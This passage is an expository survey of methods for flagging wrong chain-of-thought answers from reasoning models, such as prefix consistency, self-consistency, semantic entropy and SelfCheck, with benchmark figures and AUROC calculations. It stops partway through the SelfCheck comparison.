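# Detecting wrong chain-of-thought answers by perturbing the reasoning

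## Flagging a wrong answer without knowing the right one

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given a mathematics problem, it can write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it states a result. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a question about a car park that has three cars in it when two more arrive. A model could reply "5" directly, or it could first note the three cars and the two arrivals, then work out that 3 + 2 = 5. The chain of thought and the final answer together make up one trace.

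Reasoning models are language models trained to write much longer chains of thought, often with rewards for reaching answers that a program can check. In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) let three such models write up to 60,000 tokens per chain. The extra length improves accuracy but does not remove errors, and a wrong chain can read as fluently as a right one.

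Researchers can find the errors on a test set by checking the answer key, but someone who asks a new question has no key. A detector scores how likely an answer is to be right without access to the right answer. In *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?*, Xu, Diao and colleagues built a collection of about 38,300 cases for this task. Each case holds five traces that one model wrote for one question, and the detector has to predict whether their most common answer is right. If the score falls below a threshold, the detector flags the answer as wrong. Researchers use the answer key only afterwards, to grade the detector.

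### Perturb, rerun, compare

One family of detectors disturbs the reasoning and checks whether the same answer comes back. A model receives question x and writes chain c and answer a. The detector then applies a perturbation, which is a deliberate change to the chain, to the question or to the model's internal state, and has the model answer again. After K reruns there are K new answers, a′₁ to a′ₖ. The answer stability s is the share of them that equal a:

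s = (number of new answers equal to a) / K

The detector flags a if s is below a threshold θ. With K = 8 and θ = 0.5, an answer that returns six times has stability 0.75 and passes, but the detector flags one that returns three times, with stability 0.375. A higher θ catches more wrong answers but also flags more right ones.

Checking whether two answers are equal can take some work, because the same number can be written in different ways, such as ½ and 0.5. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) graded integers by exact matching against the key, and used a language model to check whether algebraic expressions were equivalent to it.

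The procedure assumes that right answers stay the same under perturbation more often than wrong ones. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 problems right, and a single perturbed rerun reproduces 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Then 60 answers stay the same and 40 of those are right, so an unchanged answer is right two times in three. Of the 40 answers that change, only 10 were right. If the rerun reproduced 80% of both right and wrong answers, half of the unchanged answers and half of the changed ones would have been right originally, so the rerun would not help identify wrong answers. This can happen when the perturbation is so weak that every answer stays the same, or so strong that almost every answer changes.

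The assumption is plausible because a problem has one right answer but usually several ways to reach it. A model whose reasoning is disturbed can therefore still reach the right answer another way, while mistakes can lead to many different answers. Iwase and colleagues disturbed the end of the chain and found that models returned to their original answer more often when it was right, in all 20 pairings of model and benchmark they tested. But this isn't guaranteed, because a model that has misread the question may misread it again on every rerun and give a stable wrong answer, which this kind of detector would accept as correct.

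Researchers have tried several kinds of perturbation. The simplest is to cut off the end of the chain and let the model write a new ending. Others delete, hide or corrupt a single step, or change the question by rewording it or hiding one of its numbers. Researchers with access to the model itself can also add random noise to its internal state, the numbers the network computes as it processes the text, without changing the text. Some versions use the same logic but compare a rebuilt step or a recovered number instead of the final answer.

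This resembles self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022. Self-consistency also looks for agreement, but the model samples several traces from the question x alone, with some randomness in the choice of each token. Agreement among their final answers counts as evidence of correctness. Majority voting, which chooses the most frequent answer, raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B model on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 traces per problem. To explain such gains, Wang and colleagues hypothesized that correct chains, even when they vary, agree in their final answers more than incorrect ones do.

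Fresh sampling measures how often a model gets from the question to a given answer. Two traces that end in the same answer therefore receive the same score, even if one of them got there by luck. A detector that perturbs the chain starts from one particular trace and can score the two differently. (Rewording the question is closer to self-consistency in this respect, since the model then writes a whole new chain.)

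A rerun that keeps most of an existing chain also takes fewer tokens than a fresh sample, because the model generates only a new ending instead of another full-length trace. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that majority voting lifted Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 68% to 82% on a 30-problem competition, but required 511 extra traces per problem, about 100 million tokens in all.

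### The rival scores

Two competing scores count agreement among fresh samples. Majority agreement is the share of sampled traces that end in the most frequent answer, so four out of five gives 0.8. Semantic entropy comes from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. It sorts the sampled answers into groups with the same meaning and measures how widely they spread:

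SE = −Σ P(g) log P(g)

Here P(g) is the probability of group g, and the sum runs over all groups. If token probabilities are unavailable, the share of samples in each group can stand in for P(g). Five identical answers then have entropy 0, a split of four to one has 0.50, and five different answers have 1.61 (with natural logarithms). High entropy is a warning that the answer may be wrong. Farquhar and colleagues designed the score for free text, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as one answer. Numerical answers can mostly be grouped by checking whether they are equal. Farquhar and colleagues also state that the score does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

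A confidence score needs only one trace. Some scores use the probabilities the model assigned to tokens as it wrote them. The oldest of these is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability of the tokens in the trace. A perplexity of 1 means the model gave probability 1 to every token it wrote, and a perplexity of 2 means a typical probability of one half. Some papers use response probability, which is the reciprocal of perplexity and gives the same ranking of traces by confidence.

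Perplexity looks only at the tokens that the model actually wrote. Self-certainty, which Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed as an improvement, looks at the whole distribution over the vocabulary at each position:

self-certainty = −(1/nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ log(V · pᵢ(j))

The trace has n tokens, the vocabulary has V tokens, and pᵢ(j) is the probability of token j at position i. If every token were equally likely at every position, each pᵢ(j) would be 1/V and the score would be 0. The score rises as the model concentrates probability on fewer tokens.

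DeepConf, the method of Fu and colleagues, uses a similar quantity but only for the k most probable tokens at each position. It averages their log-probabilities and reverses the sign. The score is high when one token takes nearly all the probability, because the other tokens in the top k then have very negative log-probabilities. Fu and colleagues argue that an average over the whole trace can hide a short stretch where the reasoning broke down, so they average over sliding windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and keep the lowest-scoring 10% of the windows, or else score only the last 2,048 tokens (the "tail").

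For the remaining scores, the model judges its own work. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True), in which the model proposes an answer and then estimates the probability that it is correct. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) uses a later version, in which the model is prompted for a rating of 0 or 1 and the score is the probability of the token "1", whichever digit the model would write. Stated confidence is a cruder score that the model writes out as a number, say from 0 to 100. It works without access to token probabilities, but reasoning models do not always follow the format. Iwase and colleagues could not extract a usable 0–100 rating in 27% of cases, mostly because the model had put other text before the number.

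### AUROC, and what pooling does to it

These scores have different scales, so a stability of 0.7 can't be compared directly with a perplexity of 1.3, and any threshold would favour one or the other. Detectors are therefore usually compared by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random scores give 0.5.

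Take three right answers with stabilities 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong ones with 0.6 and 0.2. They form six right–wrong pairs:

| | wrong, 0.6 | wrong, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| right, 0.9 | correct order | correct order |
| right, 0.7 | correct order | correct order |
| right, 0.4 | wrong order | correct order |

Five of the six pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. A tie counts as half a pair, so if the first wrong answer had scored 0.7, the total would be 4.5 out of 6, or 0.75. Ties are common with answer stability because a single rerun can only give 0 or 1.

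Del and colleagues chose AUROC because it depends only on the order of the scores, unlike measures of calibration, which check whether answers with a score of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. A model's stated confidence is often poorly calibrated, and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values, but either score may still rank the answers well.

Researchers most often pool the answers to all problems and pair every right answer with every wrong one. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give an example of how this can mislead in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*. A model answers two questions ten times each. On the easy question nine answers are right, and all ten get score 1. On the hard question one answer is right, and all ten get score 0. The pool therefore contains ten right and ten wrong answers, which make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, a right answer to the easy question correctly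 scores higher than a wrong answer to the hard one. Another 18 pairs are ties between answers to the same question and count as 9. In the last pair, the right answer to the hard question scores lower than the wrong answer to the easy one. Pooled AUROC is 0.9, even though the score only separates the easy question from the hard one and can't distinguish right from wrong answers within either.

Within-problem AUROC removes that reward. It compares only traces for the same problem, computes AUROC for each problem and averages the results. A score that depends only on problem difficulty is constant within each problem, so its within-problem AUROC is always 0.5, as in the example.

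The effect is large in real data. Zhou and colleagues measured the average gap in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth, across five models and three benchmarks. This score had a pooled AUROC of 0.799, but it put only 58.3% of pairs of answers to the same question in the correct order. Those pairs have little effect on the pooled figure, which is a weighted average over all right–wrong pairs, because on average 99.05% of the pairs join answers to different questions.

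Calibration has the same flaw. Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine a model that is right 95% of the time on easy questions and 5% on hard ones, with a score of 0.95 for every easy answer and 0.05 for every hard one. These scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, because both answers get the same score. In their measurements, a 0-or-1 self-rating had the lowest calibration error of the scores they compared but was the worst at telling right from wrong answers to the same question.

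Pooled AUROC is still relevant to someone with a single answer, who benefits from knowing that the model usually fails on that problem. Within-problem AUROC matters to anyone choosing among several traces or asking whether a detector picks up a fault in a particular chain of thought. However, it excludes problems on which every trace is wrong, because they have no right–wrong pairs, and these may well include problems with a stable wrong answer. In Zhou and colleagues' data, only 865 of 1,290 combinations of model and question had both right and wrong answers.

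AUROC figures from different papers are often not comparable because papers calculate them differently. Farquhar and colleagues and Del and colleagues score one answer per question and rank answers across questions, while Iwase and colleagues calculate AUROC within each problem and average the results. An AUROC of 0.80 across questions may reflect a weaker ability to detect individual errors than an AUROC of 0.70 within problems.

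### The benchmarks

Four sets of mathematics problems recur in work on these detectors:

- GSM8K: grade-school word problems, with 1,319 in the test set.
- MATH-500: a selection of 500 problems from the test set of MATH, a harder collection drawn from school mathematics competitions.
- AIME: the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with 30 problems a year and an integer from 0 to 999 as each answer.
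- HMMT: the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, whose February 2026 set has 33 problems with integers or closed-form expressions as answers.

The competition sets are hard but small, so scores on them are noisy. When Del and colleagues computed AUROC for stated confidence from a single trace, the standard deviation over repeated draws was 7.6 points on 60 AIME problems and 1.3 points on GSM8K. A lead of a few points on AIME alone is therefore weak evidence that one detector beats another. Strong models also make few errors there for a detector to find. Fu and colleagues' majority vote over 512 traces from GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 97.0% on AIME 2025.

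## Cutting the reasoning short and regenerating the rest

Iwase and colleagues call their method of regenerating the end of a chain prefix consistency. It has four steps:

1. The model writes a complete trace that ends in answer a.
2. The detector keeps the first 75% of the trace's tokens (the prefix) and discards the rest.
3. The model continues from the prefix, with the usual randomness in its choice of tokens, until it reaches a new answer a′.
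4. The detector compares the two answers and flags a as probably wrong if they differ.

The method needs the full text of the chain and a way to make the model continue from the middle of it, but it doesn't need token probabilities or a self-rating. It can't be applied directly to the many commercial models that hide their chains or show only a summary.

Iwase and colleagues use two AIME 2025 traces to illustrate what typically happens after the cut. If the first answer was right, the model often rebuilds the same core argument and reaches the same answer. If the reasoning was already flawed, the model usually continues along a similar wrong line instead of repairing it, and may reach a different wrong answer. The detector can therefore work without the model ever identifying its mistake.

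### How often answers come back

Two reproduction rates describe how well this method works. The first, r_C, is the probability that a right answer reappears after the cut, and the second, r_W, is the same probability for a wrong answer. Their difference is D = r_C − r_W.

Iwase and colleagues measured both rates for five open reasoning models: GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI, Nemotron3-30B and Nemotron2-9B from NVIDIA, and Ministral3-14B from Mistral AI. They used AIME 2025, the February 2026 HMMT set, Brumo 2025 (30 competition mathematics problems) and FrontierScience-Olympiad (100 science problems with free-form answers). Each model produced 128 traces per problem (64 for Ministral) and regenerated the end of each trace once. The table gives r_C / r_W in per cent, with D in brackets. Because of rounding, some values of D differ by 0.1 from the difference between the rates shown.

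| | FrontierScience | HMMT | AIME | Brumo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.0 / 22.3 (43.7) | 87.8 / 48.1 (39.7) | 95.5 / 61.7 (33.7) | 83.8 / 56.7 (27.1) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 55.4 / 14.0 (41.4) | 78.3 / 29.7 (48.6) | 87.8 / 42.6 (45.2) | 82.8 / 39.0 (43.7) |
| Nemotron3-30B | 50.9 / 24.7 (26.2) | 80.0 / 40.4 (39.6) | 74.7 / 38.2 (36.5) | 75.6 / 15.3 (60.3) |
| Nemotron2-9B | 45.0 / 37.5 (7.4) | 79.3 / 49.6 (29.7) | 69.5 / 43.2 (26.3) | 81.2 / 54.7 (26.6) |
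| Ministral3-14B | 56.4 / 26.0 (30.4) | 74.5 / 32.0 (42.4) | 77.3 / 26.1 (51.1) | 76.2 / 24.4 (51.8) |

The return rate for right answers (r_C) exceeded the rate for wrong answers (r_W) by at least 26 points in 19 of the 20 pairings of model and benchmark. The exception was Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience-Olympiad, where right answers returned 45.0% of the time and wrong ones 37.5%. Across all pairings, r_C ranged from 45.0% to 95.5% and r_W from 14.0% to 61.7%.

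Iwase and colleagues compared both rates with problem difficulty, measured by the share of fresh traces that solve each problem. They found that r_C climbs steeply as problems get easier, while r_W changes much less and depends mostly on the model and the subject. For the three models plotted in the main paper, r_W is roughly 15–40% in science and 25–60% in mathematics. The gap between the rates is therefore narrowest on hard problems, where a detector would be most useful, although r_C stayed above r_W in the fitted curves even on problems that a model usually gets wrong.

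### What one regeneration can detect

With a single regeneration, the within-problem AUROC is easy to derive. Take one right and one wrong trace for the same problem. The right one scores higher if its answer returned and the wrong one's did not, which has probability r_C(1 − r_W). They tie, for half a pair, if both answers returned or both changed:

AUROC = r_C(1 − r_W) + ½[r_C·r_W + (1 − r_C)(1 − r_W)] = (1 + r_C − r_W) / 2 = (1 + D) / 2

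Because the formula is linear in D, it also holds for averages over problems. The gaps in the table correspond to AUROCs between 0.537 and 0.801, with most near 0.7. Iwase and colleagues found that these AUROCs were higher than those of the confidence scores they tested in 15 of the 20 pairings.

Grading partly explains the weakest result. On every benchmark except AIME, each model judged whether its own answers were equivalent to others. If a model misses that two answers are the same in different forms, it counts a repeated answer as changed or a right answer as wrong. When Iwase and colleagues regraded the same outputs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from Anthropic, the AUROC of Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience-Olympiad rose from 0.537 to 0.603. By the formula, the gap grew from 7 points to about 21.

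AUROC does not say how many errors a user would catch. GPT-OSS-120B gets 78.9% of single traces right on AIME 2025, so 1,000 traces contain 789 right answers and 211 wrong ones. Applying r_C = 95.5% and r_W = 61.7% gives:

| | answer returns | answer changes (flagged) |
|---|---|---|
| right (789) | 753 | 36 |
| wrong (211) | 130 | 81 |

The detector flags 117 answers, of which 81 (69%) are wrong. This catches 38% of the 211 wrong answers and misses the other 130. Of the answers it accepts, 85% are right, compared with 79% of all answers before filtering.

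These figures are only illustrative. The accuracy of 78.9% covers all 30 problems, but the reproduction rates are averages over the 23 problems for which the model produced both right and wrong answers. Like within-problem AUROC, these rates leave out problems that the model always got wrong. Each of the 23 problems also counts equally, so a problem with one wrong trace in 128 affects r_W as much as one with 100.

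Flags can be much less reliable at a similar AUROC. On the same benchmark, Nemotron3-30B has an AUROC of 0.682, slightly better than the 0.669 for GPT-OSS-120B. But Nemotron3-30B is right 90.2% of the time, and regeneration reproduces its right answers only 74.7% of the time. The same calculation gives 289 flags per 1,000 traces, and only 21% of them mark wrong answers. The calculation uses average rates, but more than half of the flags must be false alarms however the rates vary between problems. The regenerated answers were 77% accurate overall, against 90% for the originals, so at least 13 in every 100 answers must have gone from right to wrong, while only about 10 were wrong to begin with.

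### Reproduction as a voting weight

Iwase and colleagues use the signal mainly to improve majority voting. They group each trace with its regeneration. If the two answers match, that answer gets a full vote, and if they differ, each gets a smaller vote. They prove that a right answer can win under this scheme when it would lose an ordinary majority vote.

The theorem covers a problem with only two possible answers, one right and one wrong. Let π be the probability that a trace is right. In a large number of groups, four things can happen:

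- The answer is right both times, with probability π·r_C, and the right answer gets a full vote.
- The answer is wrong both times, with probability (1 − π)·r_W, and the wrong answer gets a full vote.
- The answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right. In either case both answers get the same smaller vote.

Groups whose answer changed add equally to both sides and cancel out, whatever the size of the smaller vote. The right answer therefore wins if π·r_C > (1 − π)·r_W, which rearranges to:

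π > r_W / (r_C + r_W)

Ordinary majority voting needs π > ½. The new threshold is lower when r_C is larger than r_W. With r_C = 80% and r_W = 40%, close to the rates for Nemotron3-30B on HMMT, the threshold is 0.4/1.2, or one third.

Suppose 400 of 1,000 first answers are right. Majority voting picks the wrong answer by 600 to 400. Regeneration reproduces 320 of the right answers and 240 of the wrong ones. The other 440 groups cancel out, so the right answer wins by 80 votes.

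The algebra is correct, but the two-answer case is less favourable than it looks because it implies a large gain in accuracy that the experiments did not show. When there are only two answers, a wrong answer that changes has to become right. In the example, 360 wrong answers would become right and only 80 right answers would become wrong, so 68% of regenerated answers would be right, compared with 40% of the originals. In the experiments, regenerated answers were about as accurate as first answers, with differences of a few points in most pairings. They were less accurate in four of the five pairings with a statistically significant difference.

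If the two accuracies are equal, as many groups must change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In a two-answer problem, r_C can then exceed r_W only if the right answer already has a majority, so there is no gain from the theorem. Any gain must come from problems with at least three answers, where one wrong answer can change into another.

Suppose that in 100 groups, 35 first answers are right, 40 share the same wrong answer, and the rest are scattered. Regeneration gives the same answer again for 28 of the right answers but only 20 of the common wrong ones. Suppose also that as many groups switch to each answer as switch away from it. The right answer then gets 28 full votes and 14 smaller ones, and the common wrong answer gets 20 full votes and 40 smaller ones. If a smaller vote counts as half a full vote, the wrong answer wins by 40 to 35, exactly as it would in a majority vote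 over all the answers. If it counts as one eighth, the right answer wins by 29.75 to 25.

The weight of one eighth is used in PC-cubic, the variant from Iwase and colleagues that was usually their best on the hardest benchmark. They also counted how often the right answer produced more returning groups than any single wrong answer. Among problems with both right and wrong traces, this happened in 57–83% on HMMT and 74–100% on AIME, depending on the model, but in only 36% with Nemotron2-9B on FrontierScience-Olympiad.

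### Where to cut and how often to regenerate

An earlier cut removes more of the reasoning, so the model reproduces fewer of its original answers, whether correct or wrong. Iwase and colleagues tested three cut points, but only with GPT-OSS-20B. The table again shows r_C / r_W in per cent, with D in brackets.

| | keep 75% | keep 50% | keep 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 55.4 / 14.0 (41.4) | 48.1 / 8.6 (39.5) | 45.0 / 5.9 (39.1) |
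| HMMT | 78.3 / 29.7 (48.6) | 67.8 / 18.1 (49.7) | 60.2 / 12.3 (47.9) |
| AIME | 87.8 / 42.6 (45.2) | 78.6 / 28.6 (50.0) | 73.0 / 17.1 (55.9) |
| Brumo | 82.8 / 39.0 (43.7) | 74.8 / 18.3 (56.5) | 67.6 / 16.5 (51.1) |

No single cut point gives the largest gap on every benchmark. As the cut moves earlier, the gap widens steadily on AIME, peaks in the middle on HMMT and Brumo, and narrows slightly on FrontierScience. The effect on the detector's errors is more predictable: with earlier cuts, it misses fewer wrong answers but flags more right ones. On AIME, keeping 75% of the trace flags 57% of wrong answers and 12% of right ones, while keeping 25% flags 83% and 27%. Earlier cuts also take more compute because the model has to write a longer ending.

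Cutting the reasoning at the very start would make the rerun a fresh sample and the detector a small version of self-consistency. D can still be large, even though the rerun uses nothing from the original chain. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time and gives each of four wrong answers 10% of the time. A fresh sample then reproduces a right answer with probability 60% and a wrong one with probability 10%, so D is 50 points.

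A large D therefore doesn't prove that the prefix reveals anything about the particular trace it came from. With three quarters of the chain removed, the gap for GPT-OSS-20B hardly shrinks, and it grows on two benchmarks, which suggests that much of the gap may come from ordinary agreement between samples. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to score the same traces by agreement with a fresh sample, and the AUROC comparison by Iwase and colleagues doesn't include that score.

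The detector can also regenerate the ending several times from the same prefix. How much this helps depends on how the chance of returning to the original answer varies across traces. Suppose r_C is 78% and r_W is 30%, so that one regeneration gives an AUROC of 0.74. If every right trace has a 78% chance of returning to its answer and every wrong trace has a 30% chance, three regenerations raise AUROC to 0.89. But if 78% of right answers and 30% of wrong answers always return, and the rest never do, the second and third regenerations repeat the first result and AUROC stays at 0.74.

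Real traces probably fall between these extremes. Iwase and colleagues tried up to three regenerations with GPT-OSS-20B and measured voting accuracy, not AUROC. On HMMT, with a budget of 5 million tokens per problem, accuracy was 82.2% with three regenerations and 81.4% with one. On a small budget, the extra regenerations left fewer tokens for new traces, and one regeneration was usually enough.

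### Continuing from every intermediate point

Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, cut one trace at many points and compared the resulting answers. The model first writes a trace by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. A program then splits the trace wherever it finds words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm", which often mark a change of direction. Hammoud and colleagues call the pieces subthoughts.

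The model next continues from the end of each of the n pieces, producing one answer per piece. The entropy of these answers measures their spread. It is calculated as for semantic entropy (with base-2 logarithms), except that the answers come from different depths of a single chain rather than from separate traces.

Hammoud and colleagues applied this to seven open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On AIME 2024, the average entropy was lower for problems the original trace answered correctly than for those it got wrong. The continuations typically settled on the right answer early and stayed there when the model succeeded, but jumped between many wrong answers when it failed. Sometimes the original trace ended in a wrong answer even though most continuations gave the right one, which suggests that the reasoning went wrong late.

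This supports the idea that instability signals error, but the evidence is weaker than for prefix consistency. Hammoud and colleagues report average entropies but no AUROC or flagging rule. They have only one original trace per problem, so every comparison is between different problems, and entropy could be low simply because a problem is easy. AIME 2024 also has only 30 problems, which leaves few in each group when they are split by whether the answer was right or wrong.

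Taking the most frequent of the n answers raised accuracy by up to 13.33 points on AIME 2024, or four problems out of 30. That largest gain came with Light-R1-7B-DS, when the continuations used random sampling. Hammoud and colleagues write that they saw no case in which the original answer was right and the most frequent one wrong. But their results include two drops in accuracy, one of 6.66 points (a net loss of two problems) for DeepScaleR-1.5B on AIME 2024 and one of 3.33 points (one problem) for QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. Accuracy can drop only if the most frequent answer was wrong on some problem where the original answer was right.

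Some of the improvement may also come from the token limit. Each call could produce at most 8,192 new tokens, so a continuation from late in the chain could run well past the point where the original had to stop. The baseline was also a single answer rather than a majority vote with equal compute. Iwase and colleagues later reimplemented the method for GPT-OSS-20B and compared it with majority voting at the same number of tokens. With 1 million tokens, the method scored 77.8% on HMMT against 77.5% for majority voting, but 88.6% against 89.6% on AIME 2025, so it showed no consistent benefit.

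### Stability along the trace

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, reported a less encouraging result, that right answers "do not necessarily always display higher stability". They cut a trace at many points, had the model write 128 endings from each, and plotted answer stability against position in the chain to get a stability curve. Their examples are one AIME problem for Qwen2.5-1.5B and another for Qwen2.5-7B, in which right and wrong traces had similar curves. They interpret this to mean that a model can settle on a wrong answer very early.

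A related result in the same paper helps explain why both curves tend to rise. Bachmann and colleagues define the potential of a partial chain as the probability that the model will reach the right answer from it. They prove that, averaged over traces that do end in the right answer, the potential can't fall from one token to the next. The argument is short. Let fₜ be the probability of eventually reaching the answer after t tokens. Let p₁(c) be the probability of the next token c among runs that reach it, and q(c) the probability of that token among all runs. By Bayes' rule:

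fₜ₊₁ = fₜ · p₁(c) / q(c)

The average of fₜ₊₁ over successful runs is fₜ · Σ p₁(c)² / q(c). The sum is at least 1 by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so the average is at least fₜ.

This proof does not assume that the answer is right, so stability must also rise on average in traces that end in a particular wrong answer. Rising stability is therefore not evidence of correctness. Any useful signal has to come from differences in how early or how firmly right and wrong traces settle on their answers.

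Individual traces are much less regular than the average. Bachmann and colleagues measured the potential at 20 points along right traces on AIME 2024, and called a curve monotone if it never fell by more than 10 percentage points between consecutive points. Depending on the model, 15% to 45% of curves were monotone. Some right answers had almost no support in the chain before them. The potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point in 20% of the right traces from Qwen2.5-1.5B and 14% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-32B, a larger reasoning model, the share was zero.

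Bachmann and colleagues connect most of these late jumps with guessing. One trace from Qwen3-0.6B even included a statement that the reasoning did not support the number given as the answer. Prefix consistency would probably flag such answers, because the model would rarely make the same guess again. These flags would count as false alarms because the answers match the answer key, but a user who cares about sound reasoning might want them.

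The cut point probably doesn't explain why these curves seem to conflict with the positive gap that Iwase and colleagues found in all 20 pairings they tested. Every curve must reach 100% at the end of the trace, so a very late cut would hide any difference, but GPT-OSS-20B showed a gap of at least 39 points with 25%, 50% or 75% of the trace kept.

The choice of model may matter more. The published stability curves come from two small models without the long-form training of reasoning models. Iwase and colleagues tested only reasoning models, which they list as a limitation. Small size can't be the whole reason, since Hammoud and colleagues found lower entropy for right answers in reasoning models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters, although they compared different problems. None of these three studies measured average reproduction rates for Qwen2.5, so the effect of the model is still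 unknown.

Averaging alone can reconcile the findings, even if the models don't differ. If GPT-OSS-120B's average rates on AIME applied to every trace, and one right and one wrong trace were each regenerated once, the right one would look more stable in 37% of pairs and the wrong one in 3%. In the remaining 61% (the figures are rounded), both answers would return or both would change. Even a model with a clear average gap would therefore be expected to have a few problems with similar curves. The examples from Bachmann and colleagues show that stable wrong answers exist but not how common they are, which the values of r_W roughly estimate.

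### Letting another model finish

So far the same model has written both the prefix and the ending, so it may repeat its own misconceptions in every rerun. A different model could in principle write the ending. If it did not share the first model's mistakes, fewer wrong answers would recur. But it might also fail to finish good reasoning, which would lower r_C too.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested such handovers in *Reasoning Relay*, using the 5,000 test problems of MATH. Google's Gemma-3-4B and Meta's LLaMA-3.1-70B wrote complete chains. Two smaller models from the same families, Gemma-3-1B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, then continued them from the points where the cumulative log-probability reached 25%, 50% and 75% of its final value. These points may not be 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the text. Each prefix received one continuation. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

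| Prefix from | Ending by | 25% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1 alone) | Gemma-3-1B (36.3 alone) | 41.8 | 49.9 | 55.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B (68.1 alone) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (47.8 alone) | 43.6 | 53.2 | 63.8 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B (60.8 alone) | Gemma-3-1B (36.3 alone) | 36.2 | 38.5 | 42.0 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B (60.8 alone) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (47.8 alone) | 42.2 | 46.3 | 50.1 |

Longer prefixes gave better results, but no combination matched the model that wrote the prefix. The accuracies don't clearly support Lu and colleagues' conclusion that handovers work better within a model family than between families. LLaMA-3.1-8B finished Gemma's chains more accurately than the smaller Gemma model did at all three cut points, and it also did better on LLaMA's chains. It is the stronger model on its own, so ability explains the pattern at least as well as family does.

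A short prefix could even lower accuracy. LLaMA-3.1-8B solved 47.8% of the problems on its own, but only 43.6% when continuing from the first part of a Gemma chain and 42.2% when continuing from the first part of a chain from the larger LLaMA model.

These losses set a minimum on false alarms in error detection. Gemma-3-4B alone answered 68.1% of problems correctly, but when Gemma-3-1B took over at the 75% point, 55.3% of final answers were correct. Given this 12.8-point drop, at least 19% of the originally correct answers must have become wrong. The minimum is 6% when LLaMA-3.1-8B takes over instead. For chains from LLaMA-3.1-70B, it is 18% with LLaMA-3.1-8B and 31% with Gemma-3-1B.

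Bachmann and colleagues saw more benefit from partial reasoning. They gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginnings of chains from Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 rose quickly with the length of the prefix. With as little as 20% of a chain, it solved some problems it had not solved before. Chains from its own family improved accuracy more, but those from GPT-OSS-20B also helped, despite their very different style.

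The prefix thus strongly influences the second model, which limits how independent its check can be. A model that can pick up a useful insight from another model's chain may also accept a mistake in it. Neither study measured this directly. Lu and colleagues report the accuracy of the combined chains, but not how often the second model repeated the first model's answer when that answer was right and when it was wrong. Without those two rates, we can't tell whether a handover widens or narrows D.

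## Rebuilding a step, a given number or the question from what remains

Detectors that regenerate the end of a trace compare two answers from the same model, both of which may be wrong. Other detectors hide part of the problem or solution and have the model rebuild it from what remains. If the hidden part comes from the question, the detector can check the rebuilt version against the true value, which the user supplied. For a hidden reasoning step, it can only compare the rebuilt version with the model's original, which may be wrong.

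### A hidden step

Miao, Teh and Rainforth (2023), in *SelfCheck*, rebuilt solutions one step at a time, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each step, the checking model goes through four stages in separate calls:

1. Target extraction: the model reads the question and the solution up to this step, and describes in one sentence what the step does.
2. Information collection: it lists the earlier steps and the sentences of the question that the step directly follows from.
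3. Regeneration: it carries out the target using only that information, without seeing the original step.
4. Comparison: it reads both versions and decides whether the new one supports the original, contradicts it or is not directly related to it.

In their example, the problem is to find the area inside the curve of complex numbers z for which the real part of 1/z is 1/6. GPT-3.5 writes z = x + yi and correctly reaches 6x = x² + y². It then completes the square incorrectly, getting (x − 3/2)² + y² = 9/4. The target extracted from this step is to rewrite the equation in the standard form of a circle, and the only information needed is 6x = x² + y². From these, the model finds a circle with centre (3, 0) and radius 3, which contradicts the original step. The area is therefore 9π, not the 9π/4 in the original solution.

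The next two steps of the solution take a radius of 3/2 from the wrong equation and use it to calculate the area. Both steps are correct if that equation is taken as given. SelfCheck takes earlier steps as given, so a mistake should produce only one contradiction, at the step where it happened.

The step verdicts then become one score between 0 and 1:

w = 2 · sigmoid(−n₋ − 0.3 · n₀), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

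Here n₋ is the number of contradictions and n₀ the number of "not directly related" verdicts. A solution with neither scores 1. One contradiction lowers the score to 0.54 and two lower it to 0.24, while one unrelated verdict lowers it only to 0.85. Supporting verdicts don't affect the score, so adding easy steps doesn't raise it. A longer solution has more chances of a false contradiction and takes more calls to check, with 32 needed for the eight steps of the circle solution.

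Miao and colleagues compared SelfCheck with simpler checks on 100 questions from MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, using GPT-3.5 for all the checking. The table shows the average of two rates, the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, so random guessing would score 50%.

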